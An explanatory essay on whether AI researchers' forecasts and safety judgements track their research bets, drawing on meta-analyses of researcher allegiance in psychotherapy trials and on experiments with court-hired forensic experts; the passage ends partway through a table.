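# Do AI researchers' forecasts and safety judgements follow their own research bets?

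## What it means for a judgement to follow a research bet

Most published opinion on when powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive comes from the people who build it. The research group AI Impacts reports in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that 80% of the surveys it has on record questioned researchers in the field. These people know the technology well, but many have staked careers, reputations or companies on one way of building it, and their opinions often suit the approach they chose. Psychologists see a similar pattern in trials that compare talking therapies. They call an investigator's preference for one treatment *researcher allegiance*, and the tendency of results to favour that treatment the *allegiance effect*.

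In AI, the forecasts of Dario Amodei and Yann LeCun fit this pattern. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. It is building "world models", which LeCun hopes will learn from video how the physical world behaves. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year and to do Nobel-level research in several fields within two, while LeCun said that large language models would never reach humanlike intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

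Amodei and LeCun disagree just as much about danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wants the government to block the release of any leading model that fails safety tests, and writes that AI misbehaviour could in extreme cases threaten humanity. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

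Each forecast favours the forecaster's own method. But Demis Hassabis, whose company Google DeepMind also builds large language models, told the same Davos meeting that current systems were "nowhere near" human level and that one or two breakthroughs might still be needed. Hassabis and Amodei sell much the same kind of product, but in January 2026 they disagreed about how capable it would become.

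A *research bet* is the approach on which a researcher has staked work, reputation or money. A *timeline forecast* is a dated or probabilistic prediction of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers use different levels. Amodei describes "powerful AI" as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", while Hassabis reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system with every cognitive ability that humans have. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give dates years apart, even if their bets have no influence on their forecasts.

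A *safety judgement* is a stated view of how dangerous an AI system is or how well a safety method works. Someone can be pessimistic about the danger but optimistic about a method. For example, Yoshua Bengio's (2026) letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* argues that no company is prepared to build AI safely, but also says he is more confident than ever in the path to controllable AI, which his own non-profit, LawZero, is working towards.

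### Kinds of stake

Outsiders notice financial stakes first, but LeCun had an intellectual stake, an attachment to a theory of how intelligence works, before he had a financial one. While working at Meta, he already believed that language models were not the way to human-level AI, and he told the Davos audience that this view had made him unpopular there. His company's first funding, a reported $1 billion described in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), came afterwards, so it cannot have created his opinion, though it may make the opinion harder to give up.

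A *career* stake is different again. Bengio writes that for years he minimised colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, which he calls "motivated reasoning". He stood to lose the meaning of decades of work, whether or not he owned any shares.

*Community membership* is the hardest stake to measure. LeCun, who has a company that rivals Anthropic, says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk. Having friends, partners and former employers in such a movement can make it harder to change one's mind. Forlini also reports that Amodei denies being an effective altruist and that Anthropic describes its staff as holding a range of views.

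People usually have several kinds of stake in a research bet at once, and non-profits have stakes too. LawZero has no shareholders, but it has more than $200 million in commitments from the governments of Canada and Germany for work whose sole purpose is preventing a loss of control over AI.

### Three explanations of the same survey

When opinions line up with bets, there are three ways it could have come about.

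On the *bias explanation*, the bet distorts the judgement, but this doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A review that pools earlier therapy trials, *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, describes allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas and warns against reading it as a deliberate attempt to skew results.

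The *selection explanation* is that people chose the bet because they already held the belief. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* notes that therapists tend to pick an approach that fits their beliefs and experience. AI Impacts similarly argues that people who expect fast AI progress are more likely to enter the field than people who expect little.

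The *knowledge explanation* is that people who made the bet judge better because they know something that others do not. For example, a therapy researcher may prefer a treatment because earlier trials showed that it works. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* raises this possibility as an objection to reading the correlation as proof of bias.

We can learn little from survey answers alone about whether researchers' judgements follow their research bets. Suppose 100 researchers work on method A and 100 on method B, and all 200 say whether they think AI will be able to do most office work by 2035.

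| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Method A researchers | 60 | 40 |
| Method B researchers | 30 | 70 |

Bias could have produced the table in the following way. Chance decided what each researcher worked on, for example through which supervisor had a free desk, and at the start 45 researchers in each group would have answered yes. Over years of grant applications and conference arguments, 15 doubters in group A persuaded themselves that the answer was yes, while 15 believers in group B came to reject it by the same process.

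Selection produces the same numbers without anyone changing their mind. Before choosing a method, 90 of the 200 believed office work would fall by 2035 and 110 did not. Believers found method A attractive, so 60 of them joined it and 30 joined B. Of the doubters, 40 joined A and 70 joined B.

To illustrate the effect of knowledge, suppose again that researchers are assigned to the groups by chance and that 30 in each group say yes at first. Group A then runs experiments that it cannot publish. The results are striking, and 30 of its doubters switch to yes for good reasons. Group B never sees the experiments, and still has 30 people saying yes.

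All three histories produce the same table, but they call for different responses. If the cause is bias, both groups' answers need a discount. If it is knowledge, it makes sense to listen to group A and ignore the average. If it is selection, each researcher's opinion is as good as it was before the choice, but problems arise when one group answers more of the surveys than the other. AI Impacts found an uneven mix of this kind in a dataset of public predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Of the statements made since 2000, 13 came from people working specifically on AGI, 16 from other AI researchers and only 12 from everyone else.

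In that dataset, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside the subfield. AI Impacts thinks selection is a likely cause and treats the gap as a rough upper limit on the effect of selection. It also says that expertise is hard to rule out and that wishful thinking could contribute. In real groups, all three are probably present. For example, a student might choose a lab out of mild optimism, learn things there that outsiders don't know, and end up more confident than the evidence warrants.

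The psychologist Lilienfeld (2008) objected that the term "allegiance effect" sounds like a diagnosis of bias, when it names something that still needs explaining. The term is useful only if it does not imply a particular cause.

### Correlation and odds ratio

Researchers put a size on such patterns with two statistics, and the invented survey will do to show both.

A *correlation* (r) measures how closely two things go together on a scale from -1 to 1. At 0, knowing a researcher's method does not help in guessing the answer. At 1, everyone in group A says yes and everyone in group B says no; at -1, the answers are reversed. For a table with two rows and two columns, r is a fraction. The numerator is the product of the two counts that fit the pattern minus the product of the two that do not (60 × 70 − 40 × 30 = 3,000). The denominator is the square root of the product of the four row and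 column totals (100 × 100 × 90 × 110), which is about 9,950. This gives an r of about 0.30.

Group A was twice as likely to say yes, even though the square of r, which is the share of variation that the two things have in common, is only 9%. A similarly small share in therapy research should therefore not be dismissed as negligible. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and results, or about 7% when squared.

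An *odds ratio* compares the groups more directly. The odds of a yes are 60 to 40, or 1.5, in group A and 30 to 70, or about 0.43, in group B. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no link between group and answer. Group A is only twice as likely to say yes, since 60% is twice 30%, though an odds ratio of 3.5 is easily misread as "three and a half times as likely". The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages when a yes is rare, as with 2% and 1%, but the two differ more when a yes is common.

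Both statistics are the same whether the method is used to predict the answer or the answer to predict the method, so they don't show which came first. They also don't show whether the gap could be due to chance. Twenty researchers, with six of ten saying yes in one group and three of ten in the other, would give the same 0.30 and 3.5, and chance alone often produces a gap like that in so small a sample.

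### Which way a bet pushes

In AI, a researcher's stake can make their forecasts and safety judgements more optimistic or more pessimistic.

Confidence in one's own method shortens a forecast. Amodei expects powerful AI if the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as computing power grows, hold for "a year or two longer", and Anthropic's business depends on the same pattern. Doubt about a rival's method lengthens a forecast, as with LeCun on language models. But LeCun also has a reason to forecast an early date, since he told the Davos audience that world models, his own bet, would be "the next AI revolution". His forecast therefore could not be predicted from his bet alone. He concluded that human-level AI is not coming soon, according to Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs*.

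An organisation that exists to prevent a catastrophe also has an interest in alarm, because it will struggle to raise money once people stop believing in the catastrophe. A developer needs permission from regulators, customers and its own staff, and gets it more easily if its product looks safe, so one would expect the companies to be reassuring. Yet Bengio reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave speeches to the UN Security Council very similar to his own, which called for a slowdown. A cynic may answer that fear advertises a powerful product. LeCun, a critic of both companies, thinks it does the opposite and calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

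Because stakes could bias a judgement in so many directions, a critic can attribute almost any opinion to one of them after the fact. A short forecast from Amodei suits his method, and a long one could have been attributed to a wish to keep regulators calm. An accusation of bias is therefore convincing only if the accuser names the bet and predicts the direction of its effect before looking at the judgement.

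### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the explanations apart. The table gives the answer that each explanation predicts when it is working alone.

| Question | Bias | Selection | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the judgement differ by bet? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it still differ when everyone has the same evidence? | Yes | Yes | The gap shrinks or closes |
| Does it move when the bet changes? | Yes, towards the new bet | No; a change of opinion comes first | Only if the new work brings new evidence |
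| Who turns out right when the question is scored? | Errors lean towards each person's bet | The bet itself gives no advantage | People who made the bet |

**Does the judgement differ by bet?** In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. Average agreement with "Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated" was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. Field attributes the difference to knowledge, because the least worried experts were the least familiar with safety concepts. In the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

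The survey fits the other explanations as well. Worried people have more reason to read the safety literature. The safety researchers also knew less than their colleagues about everyday machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they know less. The survey included at most about ten safety researchers, largely from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which is also Field's affiliation. Industry engineers and researchers were less inclined than safety researchers to think that existing methods can produce AGI (2.29 versus 3.57), which does not fit a simple story of people overrating their own tools.

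**Do judgements still differ when everyone has the same evidence?** Therapy researchers have approximated this test. In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) looked only at comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy, which they assumed were equally good. If researchers simply preferred what works, their allegiance to a treatment should not have predicted outcomes in these comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variance in outcomes. This argument depends on the treatments really being equally good.

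Zimmerman and Marcus (2024), in *Does Researcher Allegiance Bias Outcomes in Psychotherapy Research?*, avoided that assumption by pairing studies that compared the same two therapies for the same disorder but were run by researchers with opposite preferences. If each team finds that its preferred therapy works better, a real difference between the therapies cannot explain both results. Ten of the 19 pairs were consistent with bias, counting those in which one team found its preferred therapy better and the other found no difference.

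Bengio grants that staff at the leading AI companies have access to "vastly more information" than the public, so insiders and outsiders could disagree because insiders know more, even when the insiders have a great deal of money at stake. If the two groups still disagree after seeing the same evidence, bias and selection are both still possible explanations.

**Does the judgement change when the bet changes?** The ideal test would assign researchers' careers at random. The closest available substitute is to look at researchers who change jobs and check whether the opinion or the job changed first. By his own account, Bengio changed his mind about the danger when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and he founded LawZero in 2025. That order fits selection, in which researchers choose bets that match their opinions. He also says that in the years before, he believed what he needed to believe, which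 describes bias. This is weaker evidence because it is a recollection, and it appears in an open letter urging researchers to leave the companies when his new organisation would like to hire them.

Finding out who was right requires a forecast with a date and an outcome that both sides would recognise. Amodei's prediction about software developers has a deadline of January 2027. LeCun's "never" has no deadline, so events could prove it wrong but not right. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, but one outcome can't show whether a 50% forecast was accurate. That would require scoring many such forecasts.

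Safety judgements are even harder to score. Ten years without serious harm from AI would fit both the view that there is no danger and the view that the risk is one in ten. A single correct forecast is also weak evidence of knowledge. When progress is fast, everyone who staked a career on fast progress looks well informed, including those who would have predicted it whatever the evidence.

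## Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy trials

Opinions about AI are hard to score because the events may be years away, but a therapy trial usually produces a result within months. Researchers randomly assign patients to one of two treatments, measure their symptoms and publish the difference. Many teams have tested the same therapies on the same disorders, so a reviewer can check whether teams that preferred a therapy got better results with it.

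Psychotherapy researchers often strongly prefer one of the therapies they test. The person running a trial has often invented one of them, and may have trained the therapists too. *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Maddox and Berle, 2024) cites a survey of 1,198 trials in which 793 showed signs of allegiance and only 25 disclosed it.

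Researchers also can't hide from therapists which therapy they are delivering, whereas a drug trial can keep both patients and doctors from knowing who is taking the real pill. The trial protocol *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* points out that therapists' preferences may then affect the quality of the treatment.

A researcher's preference for one therapy can influence a trial's result before treatment begins. Maddox and Berle say a researcher may pick a weak rival treatment, train one group of therapists more thoroughly than the other, or choose more skilled therapists for the favoured therapy. After a disappointing result, the researcher may decide not to publish. Most of this can happen in good faith, for instance because the most readily available therapists are the researcher's former students.

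### How reviewers measure allegiance

Because so few authors declare a preference, reviewers usually infer it from the published paper, an approach they call the *reprint method*. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, by Dragioti and colleagues (2015), used a scale from 0 to 5 that the psychologist Bruce Wampold and others had proposed. Two coders read each trial's introduction, methods and references without looking at the results. A trial scored 5 if an author had developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists, 4 if an author had only developed the therapy, and 1 to 3 for weaker signs. For the main analysis, the coders counted any score above 0 as allegiance.

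Maddox and Berle used a newer tool with seven items and scored each therapy in a trial separately.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| An author developed the therapy or advocates it | +1 |
| The first item applies, and the authors supervised the therapists or delivered the therapy themselves, or the therapists had extensive training in it | +1 |
| The therapists had more supervision or training than those giving the other treatment | +1 |
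| Patients had more face-to-face time than with the other treatment | +1 |
| The supervisor is not a recognised expert in the therapy | −1 |
| The authors cut or reordered parts of the treatment manual in a way likely to do harm | −1 |
| The authors barred therapists from responding as a reasonable therapist would | −1 |

Suppose the inventor of therapy A compares it with therapy B. The inventor personally supervises A's therapists and gives them extra training, but puts someone with no special knowledge of B in charge of the therapy B group. Therapy A scores 3 and therapy B −1. Maddox and Berle class this difference of 4 as medium, though they admit their cut-offs are arbitrary.

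Only the first item comes close to measuring what the researcher believes. Most of the others record how well the trial treated each therapy, and some of these differences could affect patients directly. For example, extra supervision might help patients whatever the researcher believes, so a correlation between this score and the outcome may partly reflect the effect of supervision. Coders also score unclear items as 0, which makes a badly reported trial look neutral.

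Another problem is that a preference may result from evidence. National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance*, a commentary on the survey of 1,198 trials, explains that the survey's coders also checked whether researchers had cited their own earlier work showing that the therapy was effective. About half of the trials coded as allegiant qualified through such a citation. A researcher who has shown that a treatment works may well know something that others do not, but under this rule that knowledge counts as allegiance.

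Leykin and DeRubeis (2009) raised a related objection, which Maddox and Berle discuss. Researchers often write a paper once they know the results, so a good result may have made the introduction enthusiastic. In 1985, Berman and colleagues had already compared the allegiance in researchers' current and previous papers and found no significant difference. The latest result therefore probably did not create the preference, but an earlier success still could have.

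Coders can miss personal connections too. Dragioti and colleagues note that an author they coded as neutral may be a former student of the therapy's inventor, which would make the measured effect of allegiance too small. *Researcher allegiance in research on psychosocial interventions* (Yoder et al., 2019) states that the field has no generally accepted way to measure allegiance.

### How large the effect is

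Lester Luborsky first raised the problem of researcher allegiance in 1975. *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 29 comparisons between therapies and measured allegiance from the papers, from ratings by colleagues who knew the researcher well, and from the researchers' self-ratings. The colleagues' ratings and the self-ratings agreed only moderately, but each of the three measures correlated with the results. Together they explained 69% of the variance in the results, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.83.

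The 69% figure is very high, and most of it is probably not a statistical artefact. Assuming an ordinary regression, three measures of pure noise would explain about 11% of the variance in 29 results. But the figure comes from only 29 comparisons, all from trials in the 1990s or earlier. Maddox and Berle mention a 1995 reanalysis of trials of cognitive therapy for depression, which found that allegiance predicted half of the variation in the results of trials from before 1987 but had no strong effect in later ones.

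The best-known pooled estimate is much lower. Munder and colleagues (2013) combined 30 meta-analyses, each pooling the results of earlier trials, and found an average correlation of 0.262. The correlation was similar across treatments, patient groups and ways of measuring allegiance.

An example with 200 trials comparing therapy A with therapy B shows how large a correlation of 0.262 is. Researchers who prefer A run 100 of the trials, and researchers who prefer B run the other 100. If all 200 are ranked by how well A did, about 63 of the trials run by A's supporters would be in the top half, compared with about 37 of those run by B's supporters. Without an allegiance effect, each group would have about 50 there. The 63 and 37 come from adding half the correlation, or 13.1 percentage points, to 50% and subtracting it from 50%. These figures count trials and don't measure how many patients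 recovered.

Dragioti and colleagues instead tested whether therapies do better against a *control* when an author has an allegiance to them. The control was usually a waiting list, ordinary care or a placebo. They took 30 meta-analyses, covering 240 trials, from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In each meta-analysis, they divided the odds ratio from trials with an allegiant author by the odds ratio from the others. This *relative odds ratio* averaged 1.31, where 1 would mean no difference.

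Suppose that 30 in 100 patients recover without therapy, and that in trials by neutral researchers, therapy doubles the odds of recovery. Then 46 in 100 recover with therapy. In trials by allegiant researchers, therapy would multiply the odds by 2.62, and 53 in 100 would recover. The paper's figure of about 30% inflation is an increase in the odds, which in this example amounts to seven more recoveries per 100 patients.

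The results also vary a lot around the average. The last column of the table below gives the 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

| Trials | Relative odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.31 | 1.03 to 1.66 |
| An author developed the therapy | 1.36 | 1.07 to 1.72 |
| An author developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 | 1.15 to 4.99 |
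| Weaker signs of allegiance only | 0.64 | 0.31 to 1.30 |
| Someone checked how therapists delivered the therapy | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.56 |
| No such check | 1.54 | 1.01 to 2.35 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.07 | 0.85 to 1.34 |
| Supportive therapy or counselling | 1.44 | 1.01 to 2.05 |
| Other therapies | 2.35 | 1.10 to 4.99 |

The effect was largest where an author had the most at stake, as we would expect if bias is the cause. However, the figure of 2.39 comes from only six meta-analyses and could plausibly be anywhere between 1.15 and 4.99. Weaker signs of allegiance were associated with slightly worse results, if anything. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the neutral researchers reported larger benefits, so the allegiance effect holds on average but is a poor guide to any single trial.

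### Bias or a better treatment

Researchers disagree more about the cause of the correlation than about its existence. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* quotes Leykin and DeRubeis's definition of allegiance as "a belief in the superiority of a treatment". Such a belief may be correct. According to the *true efficacy hypothesis*, researchers come to prefer the therapy that works better, which is also why it does better in their trials. Dragioti and colleagues cite critics who warn that, if this is so, correcting for allegiance would lead to wrong conclusions because it would remove a real advantage.

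Alternatively, the therapy may be no better in general, but its supporters may be better at delivering it. This is also a version of the knowledge explanation, but it has different consequences for patients. They should ask for a therapy that is better in general, but they gain nothing by asking an ordinary therapist for one that gets better results only when its inventor's team delivers it.

In a typical case, *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders* (Goldberg and Tucker, 2020) reports that mindfulness-based treatments did slightly better than other psychological treatments, by 0.13 standard deviations across 60 comparisons. There was no evidence that mindfulness was superior when researchers had no allegiance or a balanced one. Researchers who favour mindfulness may have inflated the results, or they may simply teach it better.

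**Study quality.** Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011) reasoned in *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* that a careful trial leaves less room for a researcher's preference to affect the result, while a real advantage should appear in careful trials too. They rated the quality of 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on criteria such as random assignment, how outcomes were assessed and the number of patients per therapist. Allegiance and results were more closely linked in the poorer trials.

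They also examined how allegiance might affect results. Differences in the treatments' *conceptual quality*, meaning roughly whether each is a serious therapy with established principles behind it, accounted for at least part of the link. This is consistent with researchers testing their preferred therapy against a weak version of its rival. In such a trial, the preferred therapy really does beat what the other patients receive, but those patients are not receiving the rival therapy as its supporters would deliver it.

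This design gives only moderate support to the bias explanation. Trial quality was not randomized, so good and poor trials may differ in other ways. Dragioti and colleagues also did not find the same pattern. Their relative odds ratio was 1.54 in high-quality trials and 0.53 in low-quality ones, although neither figure differs reliably from 1.

Munder and colleagues (2012) tried to rule out real differences in efficacy as the explanation for the link between allegiance and outcomes by studying trauma-focused therapies they considered equally effective. Across 29 comparisons from 20 studies, allegiance explained 12% of the variance in outcomes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

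The results of the 29 comparisons differed little from each other, which makes the assumption of equal efficacy more believable. Because the spread was small, allegiance may have distorted any one trial only slightly, even though it explained 12% of the variation. If the therapies are equally effective, differences in efficacy can't explain the link between allegiance and results, but skill still could, because a team can get better results with the therapy it knows better.

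**Pairs of trials by opponents.** In ten of the 19 pairs that Zimmerman and Marcus studied, at least one team found its own therapy better and neither team found the other's better. If allegiance had no influence and both trials in a pair had the same probabilities of finding the first team's therapy better (*a*), the second team's better (*b*) or no difference (*c*), this pattern would appear with probability *ab* + *ac* + *bc*. That probability can never exceed one third, however good or bad the therapies are.

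We would therefore expect at most six or seven of the 19 pairs to fit the pattern by chance. The probability of ten or more fitting by chance is at most about 6%, so the result suggests an allegiance effect but does not establish one.

*ALLEGIANCE ASSOCIATION OR BIAS?* (Zimmerman, 2021), the dissertation behind the paper, found that five of the seven closely matched pairs fitted the bias pattern, compared with five of the 12 looser matches. Real differences between the therapies were the best explanation for a minority of pairs. Zimmerman also rated allegiance by searching the web, which avoids relying on introductions that researchers may have written after seeing their results. But the bias pattern would also appear if each team were more skilled at its own therapy.

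Dragioti and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on skill. They found that the allegiance effect disappeared (0.99) in trials where someone had checked whether therapists delivered the therapy properly. They take this as a sign of bias, arguing that the advantage should have survived the check if the inventor's version were simply better.

The finding fits the skill explanation just as well. When nobody checks how the therapy is delivered, the inventor's therapists may do it properly while other teams do it badly. Checks could bring the other teams up to the same standard, which would close the gap even if nobody was biased. The difference between checked and unchecked trials is also uncertain, because the two confidence intervals overlap widely. However, in a separate regression, delivery checks were the only feature that predicted the size of the effect (p = 0.042).

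Some trials have the same therapists deliver both treatments, so that neither treatment gets more talented therapists. Falkenström, Markowitz and colleagues (2013), in *Can Psychotherapists Function as Their Own Controls?*, point out that these therapists may prefer one of the treatments, and that nobody had studied how this preference affects outcomes.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that the whole correlation arises because researchers correctly favour the better therapy. They provide much less evidence about whether the rest is due to bias or skill. The same question arises when the inventors of an AI safety method report that it works, since they may have tested it too leniently or may be the only people who know how to use it.

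### Studies that found little or no effect

Maddox and Berle found no significant link between allegiance and results in trials of cognitive processing therapy, a PTSD treatment from the late 1980s that helps patients examine their beliefs about the trauma. In the 17 trials that compared it with another treatment, its advantage was 0.07 standard deviations larger for each extra point of allegiance (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.19).

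Maddox and Berle find no evidence that allegiance unduly influenced this literature, and suggest that the therapy's structured manual may protect against it. But the data are too limited to be very reassuring. The therapy's average advantage over other treatments was 0.25 standard deviations. If the estimate of 0.07 per point of allegiance is right, a trial with three more points would show an extra advantage of 0.21, nearly as large as the average advantage. Even an effect of that size would be hard to detect with only 17 trials. Maddox and Berle also caution that finding no evidence of an influence does not show that there is none.

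Cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to change unhelpful thoughts and habits, seems to be another exception. Dragioti and colleagues found a relative odds ratio of only 1.07 for it, and suggest that its researchers have learned to run better trials. But the confidence interval reaches 1.34 and includes the overall average of 1.31, so the therapy may have an ordinary allegiance effect that they did not detect. Many of the "neutral" researchers may also have trained in it, because it is so widespread.

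Earlier reviews contradict each other. According to Maddox and Berle, Tolin (2010) found that cognitive behavioural therapy kept its advantage after a correction for allegiance. Dragioti and colleagues report that in a 2008 meta-analysis of treatments for children and adolescents, allegiance accounted for all the variation in true effects.

Wilson, Wilfley and colleagues (2011), in *Allegiance Bias and Therapist Effects*, examined a single trial in which investigators with different allegiances worked together to test three treatments for binge eating disorder at several sites. The differences between treatments were much the same at every site, whereas an allegiance effect should have made each treatment do best where its supporters were in charge. Wilson and colleagues conclude that bias does not necessarily occur in well-controlled trials. However, the investigators in this trial had agreed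 on a common design, while most of the trials in the meta-analyses were run by one side.

The newest reviews are also mixed. Schünemann and colleagues (2025) analysed 50 studies comparing humanistic therapy, which relies on an empathic relationship between therapist and client, with other approaches. Most of the studies' researchers had no allegiance to the humanistic treatment, and only about half of the humanistic treatments met the reviewers' standard for a genuine therapy. The reviewers expected both to make humanistic therapy look worse, but allegiance made a significant difference for only two of five outcomes.

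One of the two was the severity of symptoms at follow-up, where the disadvantage of humanistic therapy was 0.208 standard deviations smaller in studies without a clear allegiance against it. The difference at the end of treatment was similar, at 0.183, but not statistically significant. The review is therefore better described as inconclusive than as evidence against the effect. Schünemann and colleagues also note that most of their studies were of high quality, which may have kept the effect small. They found a link between allegiance and whether the humanistic treatment was genuine, which fits the idea that researchers test the therapies they favour against weak versions of rival ones.

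Systemic therapy treats problems as part of a family or other group. In *Is there an allegiance bias on the efficacy of systemic therapy?*, Braus, Flückiger and Gräfenkämper (2026) report that allegiance played a role in studies of children and adolescents, while for adults the risk of bias in the trials' methods mattered more.

### The reviewers' own allegiance

In their overview of 30 meta-analyses, Munder and colleagues (2013) found that the size of the allegiance effect was related to whether the meta-analysts themselves believed in allegiance bias. Those who did were more likely to find evidence of it, according to the blog post *allegiance effects* (2016).

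This correlation could have the same explanations as the original one. A reviewer who believes in the bias may be quicker to judge that a researcher "advocates" a treatment when the treatment did well. Alternatively, some reviewers may believe in the bias because they had already found it in their own data, or may have chosen to study therapies where it was strongest.

Some of the most prominent reviewers have research bets of their own. The National Elf Service commentary points out that Wampold, who developed the scale that Dragioti and colleagues used, is a leading supporter of the view that all therapies work through the same common factors and that any apparent differences between them are due to researcher allegiance. Wampold also co-wrote the 2012 study of trauma-focused therapies, which had to assume that the treatments were equally effective.

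Luborsky defended a similar view, known as the *Dodo bird verdict* after the character in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* who says everyone has won and all must have prizes. *The Dodo bird verdict is alive and well*, which Luborsky and others published in 2002, pooled 17 meta-analyses and found an average difference between therapies of 0.20 standard deviations. Correcting for allegiance tended to shrink the differences further, which strengthened their case. Supporters of a therapy that does well in trials have the opposite interest, because their therapy keeps its advantage if allegiance reflects real superiority.

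Adding a second coder does not solve this problem. Maddox and Berle's two coders agreed on every score, but both used the same seven items, so any preference that shaped the choice of items would affect both coders' scores equally.

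## Studies that assign the side or fix the data

Therapy researchers choose which treatment to favour, so a reviewer can't easily tell whether the preference distorted a result or came with a real advantage, such as skill. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the preference at random, as psychologists have done with paid court experts, or by giving identical data to people who want different answers, as social scientists have done with survey data about immigration. Reviewers of drug research can do neither, but they can compare thousands of company-funded trials with trials funded by others.

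A stake can influence research at several steps, from the question to the published conclusion. An article on drug research (Medical Xpress, 2017) lists the framing of questions, the design, conduct and analysis of a study, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. The table groups these steps and adds scoring.

| Step | What someone with a stake might do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | Compare a product with a weak rival | Sponsorship review |
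| Method | Pick the data or statistical model that gives the preferred answer | Immigration study |
| Scoring | Give the same evidence a higher or lower mark | Forensic experiment |
| Reporting | Leave out disappointing results | Sponsorship review |
| Interpretation | Conclude more than the results support | Sponsorship review; experiments on peer reviewers |

### Court experts with a randomly chosen client

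Some US states can confine sex offenders in a hospital after their prison sentence if experts consider them likely to offend again. Each side may hire its own expert, who scores the offender on standard scales. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) describes a 2008 study of 23 such trials in Texas, in which the prosecution's experts gave psychopathy scores 1.03 standard deviations higher than the defence's. But lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, so selection alone could have produced this gap.

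In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) assigned each expert's client at random to remove selection effects. They offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day course on two scales in return for some paid consulting a few weeks later. According to UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, 118 people took the course. Murrie and colleagues paid 108 experts for the consulting, although Short gives the sample as 99.

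The experts thought they were helping with a large batch of real cases. Half believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence, and each met briefly with a lawyer for that side. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the lawyers made slightly slanted remarks, for example that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and hinted at future paid work. All the experts then scored the same four offenders from the same files.

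One scale, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), requires judgements such as whether the offender is "glib". The other, the Static-99R, relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and earlier convictions. The table uses Short's figures to show how much higher the prosecution's experts scored the offenders than the defence's experts did. The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert would, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

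| Scale | Difference in standard deviations | Probability that the prosecution's expert scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| PCL-R (significant differences) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 65% to 73% |
| Static-99R | 0.14 to 0.42 | 54% to 62% |
| No effect | 0 | 50% |

The PCL-R differences correspond to correlations of about 0.27 to 0.39, so a fee and a short meeting had at least as large an effect as the average correlation of 0.262 in therapy research. The effect was weaker on the Static-99R. Short reports no significant differences on it, while the blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) says one of the four cases showed a significant difference.

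The experts were randomly assigned to sides and had the same training and files, so the gap was caused by working for a side, not by selection or differences in knowledge. However, the experiment does not separate the effects of the fee, the lawyer's remarks, the hope of more work and the feeling of being on a team. It also doesn't show which side's scores were more accurate, because there was no neutral group for comparison.

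Not every expert was biased, as UVA Health points out, but the experts were poor judges of their own bias. Murrie told Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that even after participants saw how their scores compared, they thought people unlike themselves were the most vulnerable to bias. For example, public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. An expert's sincere claim to be objective is therefore weak evidence that they are.

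In real trials, selection adds to the effect. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) asked 206 forensic psychologists who they would work for in death penalty cases.

| Would work for | Number | Average support for the death penalty (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
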